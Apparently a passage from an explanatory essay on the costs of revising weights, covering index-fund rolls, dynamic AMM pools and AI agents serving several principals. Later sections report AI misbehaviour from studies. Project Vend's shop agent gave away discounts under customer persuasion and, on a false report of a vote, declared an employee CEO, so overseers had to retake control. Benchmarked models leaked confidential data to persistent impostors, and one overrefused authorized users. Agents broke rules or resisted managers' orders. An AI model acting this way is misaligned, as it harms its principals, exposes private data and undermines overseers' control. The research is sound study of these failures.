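Commodity funds can lose more because they have to replace their holdings much more often. They hold futures, which are contracts to buy a commodity such as oil at a set price on a later date. To avoid taking delivery of the oil, a fund sells each contract before it expires and buys one that expires later. In a comment to the American futures regulator, Frenk and Turbeville note that funds following the most popular index, the Standard & Poor's Goldman Sachs Commodity Index, do this between the fifth and ninth business day of each month. Traders can sell the old contract and buy the new one before the fifth day, then reverse both trades while the funds are switching contracts.

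Mou's *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment* (2010) estimates that this cost investors 3.6 percent a year between 2000 and March 2010, or about 0.3 percent a month. The monthly figure is less than half the percentage that Li's funds pay on the amount they trade, but the commodity funds pay it every month.

Mou tested two strategies for exploiting the roll and found that their profits rose with the amount of money in index funds and fell as traders put more capital into exploiting the roll, as we would expect if the roll itself moves prices. This also suggests that the loss has probably shrunk since 2010, if more traders have joined in. However, Hamilton and Wu (2012), in *Effects of index-fund investing on commodity futures prices*, note that studies disagree sharply about whether index funds affect futures prices.

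### A pool that sets its own price

For an automated pool, we can calculate the loss exactly. The pool is a program that holds two assets, A and B, and trades with anyone who follows its formula. If it holds amounts R_A and R_B, with weights w_A and w_B that add up to one, it accepts any trade that doesn't reduce

R_A^w_A · R_B^w_B

Someone who takes out B must therefore put in enough A. For a very small trade, the pool's price for A, in units of B, is (w_A/R_A) / (w_B/R_B). Traders can profit whenever this differs from the market price, so they trade until the two match. Each asset's share of the pool's value then equals its weight. A shared AI with logarithmic utilities divides a budget between its principals in the same way.

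Such a pool normally offers traders a profit only when the market moves, but *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing* (2024) points out that it can also do so by changing its weights when the market doesn't move. Some pools change their weights to follow an investment strategy, a method its developers call temporal-function market making. Much of the research comes from Matthew Willetts and Christian Harrington of QuantAMM, a company that runs such pools and so has an interest in the results.

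A hypothetical pool holds 100 units each of assets A and B, the market price of A is 1 unit of B, and there are no fees. The pool's weight for A then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The pool now offers 1.5 units of B for each unit of A, so traders sell it A for B until the pool's price returns to 1. It ends up with 117.6 units of A and 78.4 of B, worth 196.0 in total. The original holdings were worth 200, so the pool has lost 4.0 to the traders.

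Willetts and Harrington (2024), in *Optimal Rebalancing in Dynamic AMMs*, derive what a pool holds after any change of weights, and a general formula for the loss follows from their result. Let V be the pool's value before the change and V′ its value after the traders have finished, with w and w′ for the old and new weights. Each holding equals its weight times the pool's value, divided by the asset's price. Prices haven't moved, so each holding has changed by a factor of (w′/w) × (V′/V). The trades leave the product of the holdings, raised to the new weights, unchanged. Taking logarithms gives

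w_A′·ln(w_A′/w_A) + w_B′·ln(w_B′/w_B) + ln(V′/V) = 0

The first two terms together are the relative entropy of the new weights to the old, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. If we call it D, the fraction of its value that the pool loses is

1 − exp(−D)

In the example, D is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201, so the pool loses 1.99 percent of 200. If the weights then return to 0.5 each, it loses about as much again and ends up with 96.0 of each asset. The traders have run a money pump, because the weights and the market are back where they started but the pool has lost 4 percent of its value.

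### One large step or many small ones

The pool can reduce the loss by moving its weights gradually. The table shows the total loss if A's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6 in equal steps and traders restore the market price after each one.

| Number of steps | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

Halving a step halves both the gap between the pool's price and the market price and the amount that traders exchange before the gap closes. Each half-step therefore costs the pool about a quarter as much as the full step, so the two together cost about half as much. Willetts and Harrington prove that stopping at any point between the old and new weights reduces the loss, as long as market prices stay constant and traders close the gap at each stop.

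In the example of projects X and Y, ten dips of 0.02 in A's weight cost as much as one dip of 0.2 because the AI had to exchange a whole project each time, however little the weights had moved. Smaller dips narrowed the price gap but not the amount exchanged. In a pool, they reduce both, so ten dips of 0.02 cost only about a tenth as much as one dip of 0.2. Gradual revision therefore helps most when the AI can shift its plans a little at a time, as it can with a budget, a delivery fleet or computing time.

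The same change in weights costs more when one weight is already small. Moving A from 0.50 to 0.55 costs the example pool 1.0, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 costs 3.3. Equal steps are therefore not quite the best path. Willetts and Harrington recommend averaging a path of equal steps with a path of equal percentage changes. In one example with three assets, the averaged path achieved about 95 percent of the possible improvement over equal steps. The method also raised returns by about 25 percent on average in simulations with a year of cryptocurrency prices, though they had tuned the trading strategies on the same year.

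### Trading just before a step

Small steps are less effective against a trader who knows exactly when the next one is coming. Suppose he buys 20 of A from the example pool just before the weights change. He pays 25 of B, which is 5 more than the market price, but his purchase raises the pool's price for A. The weight change raises it further. He then sells A back to the pool until the price is 1 again, making a profit of 12.5 instead of 4.0.

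Without fees, the extra profit is proportional to the size of the step, so a trader who repeated the trick at ten small steps would gain about as much extra as at one large step. A fee makes small steps less profitable to exploit, because the trader pays it on both the purchase and the sale, however small the step is. In the example, a 0.3 percent fee makes the trick unprofitable once each step is below about 0.0015, so the pool would need 67 steps to move A's weight by 0.1.

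Willetts and Harrington (2024) study this attack in *Multiblock MEV opportunities & protections in dynamic AMMs*. (MEV is the profit someone can make by controlling the order of transactions.) These pools run on blockchains, which process transactions in batches called blocks, and the pools' weights change between blocks. The attacker needs the last place in one block and the first in the next, or another trader can take the profit that the attacker paid to create.

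Willetts and Harrington ran simulations that favored the attacker, who got both places free of charge and chose the pool's holdings and the market prices. They ran about 450 million attacks on pools that limited the size of each weight change, the size of each trade relative to the pool's holdings, and how small a weight could get. Under many combinations of these limits, they found no attack that beat ordinary trading after the change, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

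The principals of a shared AI could adopt similar limits. They could cap the size of each revision, give every principal a minimum weight, and forbid large deals in the days around a revision. The ban on large deals would also block the pair of trades in Pettigrew's proof if the trader has to make them just before and just after the weights change.

### Losses in two live pools

Willetts and Harrington (2026), in *Pools as Portfolios*, measured what traders took from two of QuantAMM's own pools. The larger one held about $300,000 in Bitcoin, a gold-backed token and a dollar-backed token. The table compares two periods of two hours each when that pool's weights were changing.

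| | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | 20 | 78 |
| Total taken by traders | $51.55 | $22.00 |
| Most they could have taken | $58.19 | $35.82 |
| Taken per trade | $2.58 | $0.28 |
| Average transaction cost | $1.08 | $0.20 |

The pool in effect runs an auction. After each trade, the available profit starts near zero and grows as the weights change, until it is large enough for a trader to take. A trader who waits for more may lose it to a rival. Willetts and Harrington conclude that competition made traders accept smaller profits in January.

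Cheaper transactions could also explain the change, because they make smaller profits worth taking. An upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain cut transaction costs in December 2025. But the traders' margin after those costs still fell from $1.50 to $0.08 per trade, so competition probably played a part. Four hours of trading is very little evidence, however, and the weights may not have moved equally far in the two periods.

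The smaller pool held about $50,000 and ran on Base, a cheaper network. In January, 98 percent of trades there cost the pool less than a cent, and many earned it money. Traders were using the pool as one step in a longer chain of trades and profited from price differences between other pools.

By then, four trading programs dominated that pool, where 65 traders had been active in July. So a few competitors may be enough to keep prices fair. In Laibson's calculation, margins stayed high even with a million sellers, but his buyers misjudged the value of the offers. The trading programs can calculate exactly what a trade with the pool is worth, and if one waits, another may trade first.

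The smaller pool also outperformed a hypothetical portfolio by about 27 percentage points between August 2025 and January 2026. That portfolio had the same changing weights and traded at market prices without costs. Willetts and Harrington acknowledge that this figure combines the results of the investment strategy with the cost of changing the weights, so it doesn't show that reweighting was free.

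### Announced and hidden dates

Li found that 37 percent of exchange-traded funds follow indices of their own design, which lets them avoid announcing changes in advance and saves them 0.30 percent of the amount traded. The 7 percent of funds that spread their trades over ten days save slightly more, 0.34 percent, so gradual trading seems to work at least as well as secrecy. Gradual trading saves these funds 0.073 percent of their assets a year, but their returns typically stray from the index by about 0.106 percent a year. Li concludes that a fund can benefit from hiding either what it will trade or when.

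Announcing trades in advance, which economists call sunshine trading, can also help the trader. An announcement gives other traders time to find the money or the goods, and it suggests that the trader is following a schedule rather than acting on information they lack. The history of the S&P 500 fits this argument, because announced changes became cheap once enough traders had prepared for them. A shared AI's principals may therefore do better by publishing the dates if it deals with many suppliers, but if it deals with only one landlord, an announcement attracts no rivals and just helps him plan.

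A random revision date makes preparing for the revision expensive. The dealer in the import permit example made 0.8 by buying the permit before a revision and selling it back afterwards. Suppose holding the permit costs him 0.1 a month. If he knows the date, he can buy the day before and keep nearly all of the 0.8. If the revision is equally likely to come at the end of any of the next twelve months, he has to hold the permit for six and a half months on average, which reduces his expected profit to 0.15.

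However, a random date doesn't protect the AI from offers made after the revision. The landlord who swapped the leases could wait until the weights had changed, because he only needed to notice that the AI now preferred the other warehouse.

It is also hard to keep a date secret if the revision follows a known rule. A committee at Standard & Poor's chooses which eligible company joins the S&P 500. Outsiders still find its choices hard to predict, but Greenwood and Sammon found that picking the largest eligible company has become a more accurate way to predict them. If the principals of a shared AI vote on revisions, each of them knows the date and can trade on it or sell the information. They could avoid this by letting a program draw the date at random and reveal it only when the weights change.

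### Where the comparison breaks down

The pool loses money partly because it trades by changing its own price and waiting for others to take advantage. An AI that wanted to move from 100 of each asset to 120 of A and 80 of B could buy and sell at the market price and lose only the commission.

But many of a shared AI's plans, such as half a warehouse conversion or the second year of a research project, have no market price. Traders can correct the pool's price because they know what its assets are worth elsewhere. Without a market price, an outsider can charge whatever the AI will pay under its current weights, which is how he could get up to 4 units per round trip in the two-project example.

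Small steps also work only if somebody trades between them. If the example pool has only one trader, and he waits until all hundred steps are over, the pool still holds 100 of each asset when he arrives. He takes 3.99, just as he would have after one sudden change. Because he has no competitors, he can safely let the gap between the old and new objectives grow as wide as possible. In a competitive market, someone faster would take the profit first. Laibson and Yariv's theorem relies on competition in the same way.

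Finally, a fund's investors all want the same thing from a change of weights. When the fund spreads its trades over ten days, they share the savings. But when a shared AI spreads a revision over ten monthly steps, starting immediately, the principal whose weight is rising has on average only 55 percent of the promised increase during those ten months. The other principal benefits from the delay, and so has a reason to argue for twenty months even if the extra steps would save little.

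## AI systems that already answer to many people

A fund's weights are published numbers, so outsiders can measure what each change costs. AI systems that deal with many people mostly follow written instructions instead, and the evidence about them comes from trials and benchmarks.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the office chat platform. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

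Customers soon found that they could get discounts by asking. The agent handed out numerous discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

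The shop failed to make money. Its net value fell most sharply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The agent often quoted prices without doing research, so some of the loss came from mistakes it made without customers persuading it. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the loss came from these mistakes and how much from customers' persuasion.

The agent brought back the discounts although its objective, making a profit, had not changed. This looks like time inconsistency, because the agent dropped a plan when nothing unexpected had happened. But the customers weren't its principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a 2026 paper on loyalty in AI agents, separates the principal an agent represents from the people it talks to on that principal's behalf, and the customers belonged to the second group. They used repeated persuasion and did not revise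 any explicit weights.

We could still describe the persuasion as a change in weights. A discount takes a dollar from the shop for every dollar it gives the customer so, ignoring future sales, an AI that weighed the two would prefer to give the discount only if it counted the customer's dollar for more. Each chat might therefore have raised that customer's weight for a while. But nobody had written any weights down, so we can't distinguish this from an agent that lost track of its own decision. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too quick to agree, and also reports that memory was a substantial problem. Foresight protects an AI from some money pumps, but only if the AI can remember how it tends to behave.

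### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent had a customer database, better web search and a record of what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

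Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the manager arrived, and giveaways fell by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, so the manager was a poor check on the agent it supervised.

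Fixed procedures seem to have helped more. The agent had to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. Its quotes had higher prices and longer waits as a result, but they were more realistic. Employees had also grown tired of haggling, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get things for free when Anthropic later let them test the shop.

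Several employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. This is arbitrage, but it exploits one wrong price rather than a gap between two objectives. Another employee proposed locking in the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, with the shop and the employee paying each other the difference if the price moved. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

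The closest thing to a revision of weights was a dispute about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name, and the agent believed it without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the agent announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO. The people overseeing the trial had to take back control.

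This was much easier than the schemes in earlier sections, because it required only a false report of other people's votes. A principal who free-rides on a popular decision has to take part in a real vote, and one who buys an outside offer has to pay for it. A shared AI therefore has to check who has agreed to a revision before considering when they asked for it.

### Whether the latest request wins

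Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested models that serve several principals directly. They define the AI's objective as a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights that the researchers set in each scenario. In one test, a model receives requests from several employees whose authority ranges from 1 to 10. A chief executive might order the company to stop developing new models while an engineer asks to continue. The model has to decide which requests to accept and then carry them out.

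The 26 models' scores varied widely on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both accepting the wrong requests and rejecting the right ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9, and the small Llama 3 8B scored 14.8. When users' requests conflicted, most models also got worse at carrying out the ones they accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, followed the instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when the users agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't. Because all the requests arrive together, this test can't show whether a later request overrides an earlier one.

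Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) did vary the order in *Position, Role or Label?*, although their conflicts are between sources of instructions rather than between people. In one scenario, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a note from an earlier session each specify a different style for naming data fields. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed how the instructions reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, most with reasoning both off and on, which made 26 versions and almost 1.9 million replies.

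When the user's instruction and the saved note conflicted within one message, the models followed whichever came first 72 to 95 percent of the time. When the two came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63 percent of the time, and the later message prevailed in 16 of the 26 versions. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models were close to even. Favoring the latest request is therefore not a general rule, and these results don't show that it holds when the requests come from two people.

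If it does hold, it creates a timing game without any formal revision. In the two-project example, suppose A and B each ask for the project worth 10 to them, and the later message wins 70 percent of the time. Speaking last is then worth 7 on average, compared with 3 for speaking first, so both principals wait until just before the deadline. The operator could put their requests into one message, but this would favour whoever came first on the list. Shuffling the list would remove that advantage, but the order would still influence an outcome that the weights should decide.

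The party whose instruction the AI didn't follow might not notice. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9 percent mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count.

### Whether persistence wins

Yang and colleagues also had models guard confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some users were authorized to see. The conversations lasted up to ten rounds. In three of the four conditions, the unauthorized users claimed false authority, applied pressure or played a role. The table shows, on scales from 0 to 100, how well the models kept the information private and how well they served the authorized users at the end.

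| Model | Privacy, first reply | Privacy, last reply | Service to authorized users, last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6 | 77.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9 | 99.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.1 | 96.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 |

Persistent attackers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not against GPT-5.2, which protected the data partly by refusing many people who had a right to it. Repetition explains only part of this result. When Yang and colleagues left the attacker alone with the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points, compared with 20.2 when other users were present. GPT-5.2 did worse alone with the attacker and leaked information in 32 percent of the conversations. The presence of other principals can therefore make an AI either more or less vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

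An agent may also become firmer after it has resisted once. In an experiment from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order in 25 percent of cases when it had faced no pressure in the first round, and in 95 percent when it had already resisted a manager's verbal pressure. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because the model may have resisted the first time in cases where it was firmer anyway.

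In the same experiment, the effects of persuasion could last. When a Kimi model had broken a rule without being pushed, it corrected itself in 62 percent of cases after a neutral question. When an employee had used an appeal to costs to talk it into the violation, it corrected itself in only 20 percent. With a model like this, a principal might do better to speak early and forcefully than to wait and speak last.

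### Raters who want influence

People can also influence an AI during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard method implicitly combines their ratings by a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

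Raters can manipulate a Borda count by lying. Suppose three raters prefer response X to Y and Y to Z, while two others prefer Y to X and X to Z. If everyone is honest, X wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer Y pretend to like X least, X drops to 6 and Y wins.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists several possible defences, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate and questions that draw more information from the raters. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed instead to change the raters' weights during training. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the same rule to phone users who report on matters such as traffic. It works as follows:

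1. Every rater starts with a weight of 1.
2. The platform shows the raters two responses, for example one saying that a road is congested and one saying that it is clear. Each rater reports the probability that the first is right. The platform trains the model on the weighted average of these reports.
3. Later, the platform finds out the truth, for example from sensors in the road.
4. It multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α(r − p)², where r is the report, p is 1 if the first response was right and 0 if it wasn't, and α is a small positive number. If there were several questions, it uses the average squared error.

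The platform then repeats steps 2 to 4. All the weights shrink, but accurate raters' weights shrink more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

A rater who wants the highest expected weight should report honestly. If the rater believes that the first response is right with probability q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the one before it is smallest when r equals q. A rater who is 60 percent sure expects an error of 0.24 from an honest report and 0.28 from claiming to be 80 percent sure.

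Other formulas that seem just as reasonable reward exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a rule sets the weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, to 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60 percent sure can expect a weight of 0.3 by being honest and 0.6 by claiming 80 percent. They also prove that honest reporting isn't always the best strategy under Hedge, a common rule that multiplies the weight by e^(−η(r − p)²). With η set to 1, the same rater would do best by claiming about 68 percent.

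Hao and Duan's rule also comes with a guarantee of accuracy. With N raters and T rounds, a suitable α keeps the total squared error of the weighted average within

3√(T ln N / 2)

of the error of the best single rater. For five raters, this allows an extra error of 0.27 per round over 100 rounds and 0.027 over 10,000. The guarantee is therefore empty in a short run, since someone who answers "50 percent" every time has an error of only 0.25. The 2024 simulations used randomly generated ratings, so they don't test how real people would respond to the incentives.

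### From accurate raters to principals

The rule resembles Critch and Russell's, which also raises the weight of whoever forecast better. In their cake example, though, Alice gained by hiding her confidence because she wanted cake. Hao and Duan assume instead that raters want the largest expected total weight over time. This assumption matters most in the last round, when weight has no further use. Suppose two raters have equal weights, and the first believes 60 percent while the second reports 20 percent. If the first reports honestly, the average is 40 percent, but if the first claims 100 percent, the average rises to 60 percent, which is what that rater believes. A principal could also report honestly for years to build up weight, then lie about the one decision that matters to it.

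Even before the last round, honest reporting maximizes a rater's weight but not necessarily its share of the total weight. The report that maximizes its share is usually close to the honest one. With α at 0.4 and one other rater of equal weight who reports 90 percent, a rater who is 60 percent sure maximizes its expected share in the next round by reporting about 58.5 percent.

A larger obstacle is that the platform must eventually learn the truth. Road sensors can show whether a street was congested, but they can't show whether company A's frozen food should count for more than company B's cakes. The rule could help a shared AI decide whose sales forecasts to trust, but not how much each company's interests should count. It would be unfair to reduce a company's weight in the second decision because it forecasts badly.

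### Explicit weights and renegotiation

None of these trials and studies documents a deployed AI system whose principals set explicit weights and later renegotiate them. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in their scenarios, Hao and Duan's weights follow a formula, and Anthropic's shopkeeper had no weights. The interfaces Yang and colleagues tested didn't provide separate roles for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests in a single user role and label each with the person's name. An operator who wanted such a model to use weights would probably have to write them into its instructions.

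Models don't always follow such instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of each user's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6. The effect on the other two was unclear. In another test, the most junior employee had the highest authority, and the instructions stated that authority didn't depend on job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority matched, while three other models barely changed. Laddha and colleagues attached numbered priorities to instructions and found that no model reliably respected even two levels in 95 percent of usable replies.

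An AI may also fail to act on a change made partway through a task. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a user added a requirement after the agent had taken its first action. The agents booked the option that met the new requirement in 53.8 percent of episodes, compared with 9.1 percent when nobody had mentioned it. The test involved only one user, so agents might follow a revision less often if another principal opposed it.

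Missing revisions wouldn't protect the principals from outsiders. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of missing each revision, and the weights shift away from project X and then back. An outsider would sell it both swaps in only a quarter of cases. But in another quarter, the AI would pay to move to project Y and then miss the second revision, leaving it with a project that ranks below X under the restored weights.

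The evidence suggests that a shared AI's effective weights could differ from its stated ones, because persuasion and the order of messages can influence what it does. It doesn't show whether such an AI would make costly reversals after a formal revision, or how much its principals would lose. A fairly simple direct test would be to give an agent a budget and two projects, change the weights in its instructions and then restore them, and offer it a paid swap after each change. Researchers could repeat the test with the revision dates announced in advance, and again with the weights fixed and a customer pleading for the swap, to separate the effect of revision from that of persuasion.
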